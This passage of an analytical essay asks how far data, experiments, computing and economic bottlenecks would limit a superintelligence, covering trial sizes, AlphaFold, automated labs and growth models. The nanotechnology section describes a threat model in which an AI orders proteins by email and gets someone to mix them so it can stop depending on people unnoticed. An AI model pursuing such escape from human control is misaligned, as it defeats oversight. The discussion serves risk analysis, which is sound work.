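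Earlier knowledge can greatly reduce the number of errors a learner should be expected to make. Chernov and colleagues imagine a learner that sees the same random-looking colour picture over and over. Describing the picture takes about six million bits, so the basic formula allows for millions of errors. But anyone who has seen the picture a few times will expect to see it again, and they prove a tighter bound that depends only on the information missing from past observations. A superintelligence that had read the scientific literature would also start far ahead of a learner that knew nothing, but it would still be held back by the lack of information that the literature doesn't contain.

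No computer can run Solomonoff's learner, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the problem of prediction solved, "ignoring computational issues". The bound also covers only what the learner observes. If two theories always predict the same observations, the learner can predict without error and still be unable to determine which theory is true. Where the world is random, the irreducible error remains.

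### How many patients a trial needs

The imaginary drug from earlier sections is meant to cut deaths within five years from 10% to 8%. To test it, doctors would give the drug to one group of patients and the best current treatment to another, then count the deaths. Chance alone will make the two counts differ. By convention, researchers accept a result only if a drug with no effect would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. They also want a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting a drug that does work. A simple version of the standard formula gives the number of patients in each group:

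*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% rule and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. With 3,200 patients in each group, doctors would expect about 320 deaths without the drug and 256 with it. Chance typically moves the difference between the two counts by about 23, so a gap of 64 will usually be large enough to detect. With 300 patients in each group, the expected gap would be only 6 deaths, smaller than the 7 by which chance would typically move it.

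A more intelligent statistician couldn't learn much more from the same counts. Knowing more about each patient would help a little. The blood test in the previous section, which divides patients into a group with an 18% risk of death and a group with a 2% risk, explains some of the variation in who dies. Adjusting for it would reduce the number of patients needed by about 7%.

Changing the question helps much more. The table applies the same formula to other trials that a superintelligence might propose.

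| Trial | Deaths without and with the drug | Patients per group | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original drug | 10% and 8% | 3,200 | 5 years |
| Only patients with a positive blood test | 18% and 14.4% | 1,640 | 5 years |
| A better drug | 10% and 5% | 430 | 5 years |
| A near-cure | 10% and 1% | 100 | 5 years |
| Original drug, first-year deaths only | 2% and 1.6% | 17,300 | 1 year |

The number of patients a trial needs depends on the square of the difference in death rates, so finding a better drug reduces the data needed more than any improvement in the analysis would. *The Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE) Trial*, a protocol for a hospital study, calculates that 748 patients per group would be enough to detect a fall in deaths from 6% to 3%, but that detecting a fall to 4% would take 1,863.

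The last row of the table shows that adding patients can partly make up for a shorter trial. That row assumes that deaths are spread evenly over the five years and that the drug starts working at once. Even then, the trial would show only that the drug saves lives in the first year. Some drugs stop working later, and others do harm that takes years to appear.

A reliable early marker could shorten the wait without requiring so many patients. If a change in a blood substance within three months predicted survival, for example, doctors could measure the substance instead of waiting for deaths. But a marker can be misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. In a later trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a dummy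 pill. Showing that a marker is valid requires earlier trials that recorded both the marker and the deaths. A superintelligence might find a valid marker in old records, if somebody had measured it.

Understanding the biology could also reduce the number of patients needed, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. If the drug works as intended, the full trial will typically produce evidence that favours "it works" over "it does nothing" by about 50 to 1, so someone who began at even odds would end at 50 to 1. A superintelligence that was already, and justifiably, 90% sure could reach the same odds with about 1,400 patients in each group. But to show that its 90% could be trusted, it would need a record of similar predictions tested in other trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, although the scientists behind them usually had a plausible account of why they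 would work.

Enough intelligence could therefore make the trial shorter or smaller, perhaps much smaller. But unless someone finds a valid marker, nobody can show that this drug cuts five-year deaths to 8% without several years of data on patients. Even then, a regulator might not accept the marker.

### A webcam and a falling apple

Yudkowsky argued the opposite in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 and Einsteins are common. One night the stars begin to flicker, one every second, in a pattern of bright and dim. The flickering stops after six weeks, having delivered about four million bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a grid, and after years of study they are left with two theories. The grid may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may encode a simple kind of computer program.

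Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The scientists eventually learn the physics of the senders' world. The senders are slow and rather stupid aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. Humanity persuades the aliens to give it access to their internet, orders proteins from their laboratories, and uses them to build microscopic machines, all in three of the aliens' days.

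Yudkowsky argues that people come nowhere near making full use of what they see. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would think of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that there is a limit, since one bit of observation can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but he thinks it is vastly higher than people imagine. He compares it to the limit on a supernova's power, which is still far too high for a fireproof suit to protect anyone.

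In some ways, the story supports the view that some answers need new data. The best minds on Earth spend ten years unable to choose between two theories, then settle the matter in about two minutes once they have new data. They have to revise the winning theory after a third grid arrives. Before humanity builds its machines, it reads the aliens' physics papers and learns from experiments the aliens had already done.

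The pseudonymous physicist titotal examines the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* and grants that a few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the way its markings move suggests that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. Three frames can show that it is speeding up. After that, each new frame adds less information, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

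The frames wouldn't show that masses attract one another, which is the central idea of Newton's theory. Two apples falling side by side speed up equally and don't visibly move toward each other, so they seem to be evidence against it. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds it would move each apple by about a nanometre. Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out draughts when he measured such a force in the 1790s.

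Simpler explanations than Newton's fit the frames equally well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture. titotal then reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer animations whose code contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

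The spaceship example also slightly supports Yudkowsky's argument. Einstein began from the idea that gravity and steady acceleration have the same effects inside a small closed room. A superintelligence that wondered whether its camera was on a spaceship would have had the thought that led Einstein to general relativity. That is a reason to expect it to think of the theory, but not evidence that the theory is true.

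In the readers' discussion of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, one critic pointed out that Newton's theory and general relativity predict practically the same force on an apple. The frames therefore aren't evidence for Newton over Einstein either, and the choice depends on which theory is simpler. The critic thought general relativity might be simpler for a mind that found curved space as natural as we find flat space. titotal conceded that it may have been the simplest theory for Einstein, who already knew about electromagnetism and the speed of light, but not for a machine with three frames. The critic declined to defend the claim about three frames.

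Another argument in the same discussion was that a few pictures might hold more than enough information to identify the basic laws of physics, since the laws might fit into less than a kilobyte and the pictures contain megabytes. The reply was that a theory also has to explain how the laws produce these particular pixels, which involves a camera, a planet and an apple tree. Those details take far more bits than the laws, so an ideal learner might prefer the wrong laws if they made the details easier to describe. Nobody calculated how many bits either part would take, so the discussion didn't settle how much an ideal learner could infer from a short video.

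titotal is right that three frames wouldn't be enough to know that general relativity is true, and Yudkowsky may be right that they would be enough to think of it. In practice a superintelligence could read a physics textbook. Genewein and colleagues offer a more realistic test by imagining a modern AI model trained only on writing from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. Some of what it lacked would be concepts, such as calculus, which thinking can supply. Johannes Kepler had published his laws of planetary motion decades before Newton explained them. But nobody before Newton had measured the colours of light that hydrogen gives off, and physicists relied on such measurements to work out quantum mechanics.

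### When the laws are known but the sums are too long

Physicists have known the equations that govern ordinary atoms and molecules since the 1920s, so in principle a superintelligence could calculate how a new drug or material behaves instead of making it. The calculation is difficult because every electron affects every other. Suppose a small piece of salt crystal has 28 electrons, each with three coordinates, and a computer allows only ten values for each coordinate. A full description of their joint state contains 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

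Chemists use approximations instead. With one common type, a calculation takes about a thousand times as long when the number of electrons increases tenfold. With a more accurate type, it takes ten thousand times as long, so a calculation that takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons would take two years for 1,000 and about 19,000 years for 10,000. The more accurate type can also be wrong by several per cent, even for a material as simple as diamond.

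These figures describe particular methods and don't prove that better ones are impossible. In 2025 Meta and its partners released the results of more than 100 million quantum-chemistry calculations. AI models trained on them can give similar answers about 10,000 times faster. Microsoft researchers trained another model, Skala, on fewer but very accurate calculations, and it predicted the energies of small molecules about as accurately as good experiments measure them. Neither project needed new measurements for its training data, so both support the view that computing can replace some experiments.

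Even a perfect calculation needs to start from the right facts. The properties of a real piece of silicon depend on its impurities, its temperature and the flaws in its crystal, and someone has to measure those. Sometimes the easiest way to find out what a material does is to make a sample and test it.

### Building nanomachines at the first attempt

The argument about data matters most in a dispute about molecular nanotechnology, or machines built from individual atoms. Yudkowsky has described a superintelligence that designs proteins, orders them by email from a company that makes proteins, and persuades someone to mix them. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones. If this worked without trial runs, a dangerous AI could stop depending on people before anyone noticed.

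*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* accepts for the sake of argument that nanobots are possible, but claims that nobody could design a new kind without repeated experiments in a very good laboratory, because the necessary measurements don't exist yet. An engineer can design a circuit board that works first time only because other people have already tested every chip on it, and no one has a catalogue of tested parts for nanomachines. Simulating everything would take too much computing. Living cells are existing nanomachines, but getting them to communicate and run software would also take a lot of research. An AI couldn't easily hide the work inside unrelated experiments, because those wouldn't produce the right data.

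Yudkowsky replied that people had used this style of argument with him in 2008, when they said that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. At the time he claimed only that one could predict this for proteins chosen to be easy. AlphaFold, which is far from superintelligent, now predicts the shapes of many natural proteins. He added that a designer has an advantage over a scientist because the designer can choose molecules that behave predictably.

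Other replies developed this point about design. Engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses, by making them stronger than necessary. A superintelligence could similarly leave wide safety margins, include backup mechanisms, and design the first machines to test and correct the next ones. It would also make fewer mistakes than people, who run experiments partly to catch their own errors.

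Critics answer that safety margins require some idea of what might go wrong, and that engineers have usually learned this from failures. Suppose a design has 50 new parts, and each has a 95% chance of working as predicted. The chance that all 50 work at the first attempt is about 8%. One round of tests would probably reveal two or three faulty parts, which the designer could then replace. Backup parts would make the first attempt more likely to succeed, but only if they didn't fail for the same reason as the originals.

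Whether a first attempt would succeed depends on how accurately the behaviour of such parts can be predicted from existing data, which neither side has shown. The case for repeated experiments gives reason to doubt that it would succeed, but doesn't rule it out. The post concludes only that people who controlled the laboratories could probably delay the machines by years. It predicts that this will change over several decades if robots and automated factories improve. Someone planning safeguards shouldn't rely on the first attempt failing, since a superintelligence might be able to try again.

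### Where AlphaFold's data came from

AlphaFold supports both sides. It can predict a protein's shape without a new experiment on that protein. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 shapes that other scientists had measured, mostly by firing X-rays at crystals. Scientists had been collecting these in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. The organisation that runs the American part of the database estimates that repeating the measurements would cost about $100,000 each, or $17 billion in total.

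AlphaFold also compares the protein with related proteins from other species. If two parts of the chain touch, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other. Evolution in effect tested billions of variants, and the survivors carry information about which parts touch. Nobody has a comparable record for machines made of diamond or other materials that life doesn't use.

AlphaFold therefore refutes the claim that protein shapes were too complicated to predict. But it learned from known protein structures, so it doesn't show that a machine could have predicted the shapes from the laws of physics alone. A superintelligence with better methods of calculation might be able to do that.

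### Problems that check their own answers

In some fields a machine can produce all the data it needs. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess without human games, starting from the rules and playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. During each game it looked ahead from the current position to find a better move than its first guess. It then trained itself to guess that better move immediately, so its next search started from better guesses. The rules determined who had won, so every game gave it a reliable result to learn from.

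Mathematics works in a similar way. When OpenAI's system produced its 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force, a computer program could check each step, and a failed attempt used only computing time. But the proof is about the equations, which don't describe real water accurately at very small scales because water is made of molecules. The proof therefore doesn't show that water in a pipe could ever reach infinite speed. Finding out what real water does under extreme conditions takes measurements.

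Genewein and colleagues point out that more computing power produces more useful data wherever good simulators exist. Chess has a perfect simulator, because a simulated game is a real game. A simulated patient only approximates a real one, so if the simulation leaves out a side effect, even a million simulated trials won't reveal it.

### Simulations and automated laboratories

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI is reducing the number of experiments needed in some parts of biology but not in others. One success is the design of antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise invaders. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery used its model Chai-2 to design antibodies for 52 targets, with no more than 20 designs for each. For half of the targets, at least one design attached as intended. Laboratories had usually screened thousands or millions of candidates to find one that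 did. But attaching to a target is only the first requirement for a drug, and is little evidence that the drug is safe or helps patients.

Predicting how a whole cell will respond has gone less well. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues reported testing several large AI models on the basic task of predicting how a cell's activity changes when scientists alter one or two of its genes. None beat very simple methods, such as adding together the effects of the two separate changes. Better models may do so, but the models tested could not yet replace the experiments.

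AI can also suggest explanations much faster than people can test them. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, suggested within two days how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top suggestion matched the answer that José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had reached after years of work but not yet published. The system had access to some of the team's earlier papers, which contained part of the answer. Much of the team's time had gone into testing the idea, which the system didn't do.

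Automated laboratories mostly speed up experiments instead of making them unnecessary. In 2025 a group led by Milad Abolhasani at North Carolina State University described a robotic laboratory that makes tiny crystals in a continuous stream of liquid. Earlier versions waited for each reaction to finish before measuring it. The new one constantly changes the mixture and measures it as it flows past, which produces at least ten times as much data in the same time. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let GPT-5 plan experiments for an automated laboratory that made a protein outside living cells. The cost of making the protein fell by 40% after the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures.

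A robot can test thousands of mixtures at once, and each reaction takes only hours, but measuring a five-year death rate takes five years. Researchers can get an earlier result by enrolling more patients, but only if they measure something other than the five-year death rate.

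## The view that intelligence is one input among several

A drug trial needs nurses, hospital beds and several years, and a cleverer plan doesn't produce more of them. Economists call these complementary inputs because intelligence needs them and adds little when they are scarce. People who take this view try to work out how much a superintelligence would add while everything else stayed scarce, and don't usually claim that it would fail at a task.

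### What being smarter is worth

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He is applying the economic idea of marginal return, which is the extra output gained by adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. In his example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

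The system Amodei has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and it can direct experiments through a computer but has no body. He thinks such a system would make more than a little difference but would not transform the world within days. He lists five things that would limit it.

| Factor | Amodei's example | What he expects |
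|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another | A project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration, however intelligent the researchers |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Superintelligent physicists might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner |
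| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic | Even a very powerful AI could usually predict it only slightly further ahead than today's computers |
| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits | A well-behaved AI would respect these constraints, so some advances would have less effect than they could |
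| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | These limits are absolute |

Amodei expects the returns to intelligence to differ from task to task. In biology, he estimates that more than half of all progress comes from major discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which occur about once a year. He thinks these discoveries could be made at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, partly because the same few people tend to make them. He also points out that biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. He therefore expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

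The CRISPR story is weaker evidence than it looks, because only part of the 25-year delay was due to a shortage of ideas. During those years biologists sequenced many more genomes and ran the experiments that showed what the bacterial system does. A superintelligence in 1990 would not have had those results.

Dario Amodei thinks AI will gradually find ways around many of the limits, but he also assumes that they will keep even far smarter systems from achieving much more. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), expects slower progress than Amodei does because he gives more weight to human failings and present institutions. Others expect faster progress. In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of Amodei's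 bottlenecks.

### How much an unlimited input adds

Amodei's list doesn't include a way to calculate how much a scarce input holds back the rest. Economists have a standard formula for this. Suppose an economy produces output *Y* from two inputs, thinking *X* and everything else *Z*. The formula is

*Y*^(−*r*) = *aX*^(−*r*) + *bZ*^(−*r*), with *r* = (1 − σ)/σ.

The constants *a* and *b* reflect how important each input is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, firms use σ% more of it relative to everything else. When σ is below 1, *r* is positive and output depends mostly on the scarcer input.

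If firms pay for each input according to what a little more of it would add, then the share of income that goes to thinking is *s* = *a*(*X*/*Y*)^(−*r*). So the first term on the right of the formula equals *sY*^(−*r*), and the second equals (1 − *s*)*Y*^(−*r*). Now let thinking become unlimited while everything else stays the same. Because *X* has a negative exponent, the first term shrinks to zero. The new output *Y*′ satisfies

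*Y*′^(−*r*) = (1 − *s*)*Y*^(−*r*), so *Y*′/*Y* = (1 − *s*)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 1/(1 − *s*). The same formula applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a shopping trip. The ride takes two-thirds of the time, so instant travel would make the trip three times as fast.

The gain depends heavily on both the share and the elasticity:

| Share of the unlimited input | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
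|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
| 30% | 17% more | 43% more | 2.9 times as much |
| 90% | 2.7 times as much | 10 times as much | 1,000 times as much |

As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit. When σ is 1 or more, the gain has no ceiling, because enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs (σ) is 0.5, free and unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. The gain is small because software can't easily replace other inputs. For example, a restaurant with perfect software still needs cooks, ingredients and a building.

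The calculation also assumes that nobody changes jobs. Suppose thinking workers, manual workers and machines each receive a third of all income. With σ at 0.5, unlimited artificial thinking raises output by 50%. But if the thinking workers all took up manual work and were as good at it as the existing workers, output would instead double. With σ at 0.3, their move would raise the gain from 19% to 48%. Few lawyers would make good electricians straight away, so the actual gain is probably between the two figures in each case.

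### A century of weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I*, by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), gives the most detailed forecast based on this idea. It models the economy as a long list of tasks, all of them necessary. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A machine can completely replace a person within a task, but doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing less of another, because a firm that designs products brilliantly but can't deliver them earns nothing. The paper calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

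Their main evidence for a low elasticity comes from studies of how easily machines in general replace workers. One review of that research found an average of 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures, because the figures also include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. Computers are a second piece of evidence. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it as it became cheaper that its share would have risen.

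To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took them over. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, a rate that halves the remainder about every 40 years. They calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower.

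Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including some in research. That raises output and pays for more research, so growth speeds up. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

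| Scenario | How much faster machines improve than people | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues the historical pattern | 3.6 points a year, as in private business | 2.0% at the start, 2.5% by 2075 |
| Every industry improves like the computer industry | 9.5 points a year | 4.2% at the start, above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |

In the first scenario, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant, and it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do everything. In the second, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This result shows that nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating once machines can do everything, though infinite income isn't a realistic forecast. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the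 rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

The results are sensitive to the elasticity. In slides from January 2026, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 instead of 0.3. Automating all cognitive work, which they took to be a third of the economy, then raised output by 50%, compared with less than 20% in the March paper. The long-run forecast changed too. It depends on a number Φ, which measures how strongly automation and research reinforce each other. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at

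Φ*n*/(1 − Φ),

where *n* is the growth rate of the population. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Φ was 1.40 in January and 0.95 in March, when the formula gave a long-run growth rate of 19% a year. With Φ at 0.90 it would be only 9%. Nobody can measure these quantities accurately enough to tell such cases apart, so the model is a poor guide to the very long run. The forecast of slow change over the next few decades is sturdier, because it came out of both versions.

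By May the figures had changed again, and a Stanford talk by Jones, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), showed growth reaching 13% in the faster scenario, up from nearly 10%. Jones published an article with the same title in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that summer. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the article calculates that if AI replaced all cognitive labour, taken as half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by 19%, the figure the formula gives when σ is 0.2. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the usual American rate of 2%. That rate has barely changed in 150 years, despite electricity, engines and the internet, so even this "modest" result would be unprecedented in modern American history.

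### Plenty of thinking, too few hands

Konrad Kording, who studies AI, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, wanted to turn the quarrel between their fields into a disagreement about numbers. Their paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), divides the economy differently, into tasks that someone could do remotely and tasks that require a physical presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought.

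Kording and Marinescu's central idea is that physical things change the world and intelligence makes the changes less wasteful. A better controller helps a car factory produce more and scrap less. Once the machines are running at their mechanical limits with no waste, an even better controller adds nothing. They call this "intelligence saturation". In their model, if the physical side stays fixed while AI grows without limit, output rises towards a ceiling and levels off.

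The ceiling on output may be high. Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution between intelligence work and physical work at 0.6. If remote work earned 70% of all income, their formula would allow output to rise about sixfold before levelling off. Nobody has measured this elasticity. Kording and Marinescu took the figure from studies of how easily machines replace workers in American factories, reasoning that machines are roughly physical and workers roughly supply intelligence.

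Proponents of this view also offer direct evidence that the returns to intelligence diminish. The very highest earners have slightly lower cognitive ability, on average, than people who earn a little less. An American study of gifted children turned away two future Nobel Prize winners because their IQ scores were too low. Computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth. In a Danish study, workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time.

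Most of this evidence has little bearing on superintelligence. The highest earners and the future Nobel laureates all fall within the narrow range of human intelligence, and factors such as luck and ambition affect careers. A person who is slightly cleverer than a rival is very different from a million fast copies of an expert. The Danish workers used early chatbots that could help with parts of a job but couldn't do all of it. The computer evidence is the most relevant because it concerns an enormous increase in one input across a whole economy, but computers of that era couldn't decide what to calculate.

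In the model, automating one kind of work can raise or lower wages in another, depending on which of two effects is larger. If AI takes over the design of buildings, plans become cheap and plentiful, so developers want more builders, and builders' wages rise. But architects who have lost their work may look for building jobs, which pushes those wages down.

In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, the amount of AI stays fixed while it takes over more and more remote tasks, and wages rise at first and then fall. They chose some of the parameter values to illustrate this pattern, so it is a possibility rather than a forecast. When they give physical work more weight in the economy, wages rise throughout. When the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. When it doubles only every two years and remote work can easily replace physical work, wages fall before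 AI has taken over every remote task and later grow without limit.

So the same number has opposite effects on output and, for a time, on wages. If online lessons can replace a classroom, the economy benefits more from cheap intelligence, but teachers' wages lose their protection. Jones cites radiologists as workers who have kept this protection so far. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks.

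### Robots, and production that changes shape

After hearing Jones give a talk on the model, Peter McCluskey replied in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while the highest rate Jones considers for that year is 13%. An economy growing at 30% doubles in two years and eight months, compared with a little under six years at 13%.

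McCluskey attributes nearly all of this difference to robots. Jones and Tonetti think people will still do some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused patient overnight. McCluskey expects robots to match a typical person at general work by about 2030. He argues that AI systems became general learners about a decade ago, too recently to have much effect on the model's economic data, which end between 2017 and 2023. The length of the tasks AI can complete on a computer has been growing fast, and he expects physical work to follow the same pattern. In his view, software no longer holds robots back much, and the remaining problems are mostly ordinary engineering.

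He also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is largely right within Jones and Tonetti's model. If machines can do every task, including building more machines, output can grow as fast as the machines multiply. But the model leaves out land, energy and raw materials. If one of those became the weak link, the elasticity would matter again. McCluskey accepts that such limits, including energy, will remain after 2030.

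His argument depends mostly on his date for general-purpose robots, and the evidence for that date is mixed. He cites two research projects in which robots learned delicate handling tasks. But Kording and Marinescu point out that the price of industrial robots fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025 and is now falling much more slowly. The price of AI for a given task, by contrast, has been halving roughly every six months. Jones notes that more than twenty years after robot cars completed a desert race in 2005, humans still do most of the driving. On the other hand, a cheap robot arm was of little use without software that could handle unfamiliar objects, so old trends in robotics may not predict what happens once such software exists.

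Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises different objections to Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, new ideas improve machines across the board, with no extra effort on bottlenecks. In reality, inventors concentrate on bottlenecks because removing one can be very profitable. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI in particular. And it assumes that research will respond to money and past discoveries as it always has, although AI may help scientists choose better experiments. Coey suggests adding a supply of digital workers that grows with investment. All of these changes would probably raise the forecast, but Coey hasn't calculated by how much and acknowledges that refuting the model would require an alternative one.

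The elasticity σ may rise as people reorganise production. A hospital with unlimited artificial doctors and the same number of beds can't treat many more patients this year. Over twenty years it could move much of its care into patients' homes, with remote monitoring and fewer beds. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into remote ones. If AI could supply unlimited amounts of a third of the economy's work, output would rise by 19% with σ at 0.3 and would more than triple with σ at 0.75.

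Substitution could instead become harder as machines take over the easy tasks, because the tasks that remain may be those where machines are a poor substitute. Kording and Marinescu think this is likely for intelligence tasks. The falling income share of computers also suggests that 25 years of reorganising offices and shops around them didn't make computing a good substitute for other inputs. This is the best available evidence against a high elasticity of substitution, but it comes from machines that needed people to operate them.

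### Experiments inside the AI companies

Computing power for experiments may limit progress even in AI research, where intelligence should overcome bottlenecks most easily because the work takes place almost entirely on computers. A researcher with an idea for training a better model usually has to train one to find out whether the idea works. If artificial researchers produce a thousand ideas a day and their company's computers can test only ten, the other 990 have to wait.

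Experiments do seem to use a lot of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development computing power on experiments and other research, rather than on the final training of models it released.

If computing makes up 60% of a laboratory's research costs, people make up the other 40%, and σ is 0.5, then under the formula unlimited artificial researchers would make progress only about 1.7 times as fast. If those researchers also found ways to learn as much from a tenth of the computing, progress would be about 17 times as fast. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much cleverness can reduce the computing that experiments need.

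Past research has greatly reduced the computing needed to train AI. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, reported in 2020 that training a program to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times less computing in 2019 than it had originally. If each experiment needs less computing, the same machines can run more of them, which is evidence against a fixed limit. But researchers made these gains while their supply of computing was also growing quickly, so the figure doesn't show how large the gains would have been without the extra machines.

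In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their first calculation put it well above 1, which means that more researchers could make up for less computing. Their second assumed that researchers must test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, which keep growing. It put the elasticity near zero, which means that extra researchers are almost useless without extra computing. Which estimate is right depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. If a superintelligence could predict the results of large experiments from small ones, a shortage of computing power would limit it much less.

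### From the whole economy to a single task

All these models concern economy-wide totals. They can support a prediction such as "AI will not double American growth before 2040" if the shares, the elasticity and the pace of automation are about right. For three reasons, they can't show that a superintelligence would fail to cure a particular disease by then.

Tasks need different mixes of inputs, and a mathematical proof needs almost nothing except thinking. If thinking makes up 99.9% of the cost and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, unlimited thinking would make the work a thousand times as productive. AI could therefore solve famous problems in mathematics while hardly affecting national income.

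A single project can also take scarce inputs away from others. The trial of the imaginary drug needs about 6,400 patients. Hospitals couldn't run ten times as many trials as they do now without more staff, but they could run this one first if someone paid enough or the government insisted. A shortage that holds back the whole economy might therefore not delay a project that gets priority. Priority can't shorten the five years of waiting, though, because one trial can't take time from another. Someone who denies that a superintelligence could finish a task by a given date should therefore name the scarce input and explain why the task couldn't get enough of it.

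National income is a poor measure of what a task is worth. Conversable Economist points out that several more decades of healthy life might matter more to people than anything AI does for economic growth. A cheap cure could even reduce measured national income if it replaced expensive treatment.

Harm can also come much faster than growth. Jones warns that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may speed up its risks, because an attacker needs to break only one link. For example, someone could use a powerful AI to hack the existing financial system without the laws, staff, machines and years of work needed to build a better one.

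## The view that other people's information and incentives set limits

Some economists think other people's information and incentives would limit a superintelligence even if it had all the computing power and laboratories it wanted. A seller may hide the lowest price she would accept, a rival may copy a good strategy, and a customer may refuse to pay for something useful. Unlike a shortage of nurses or hospital beds, these limits come from people acting in their own interests.

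### Knowledge scattered among millions of people

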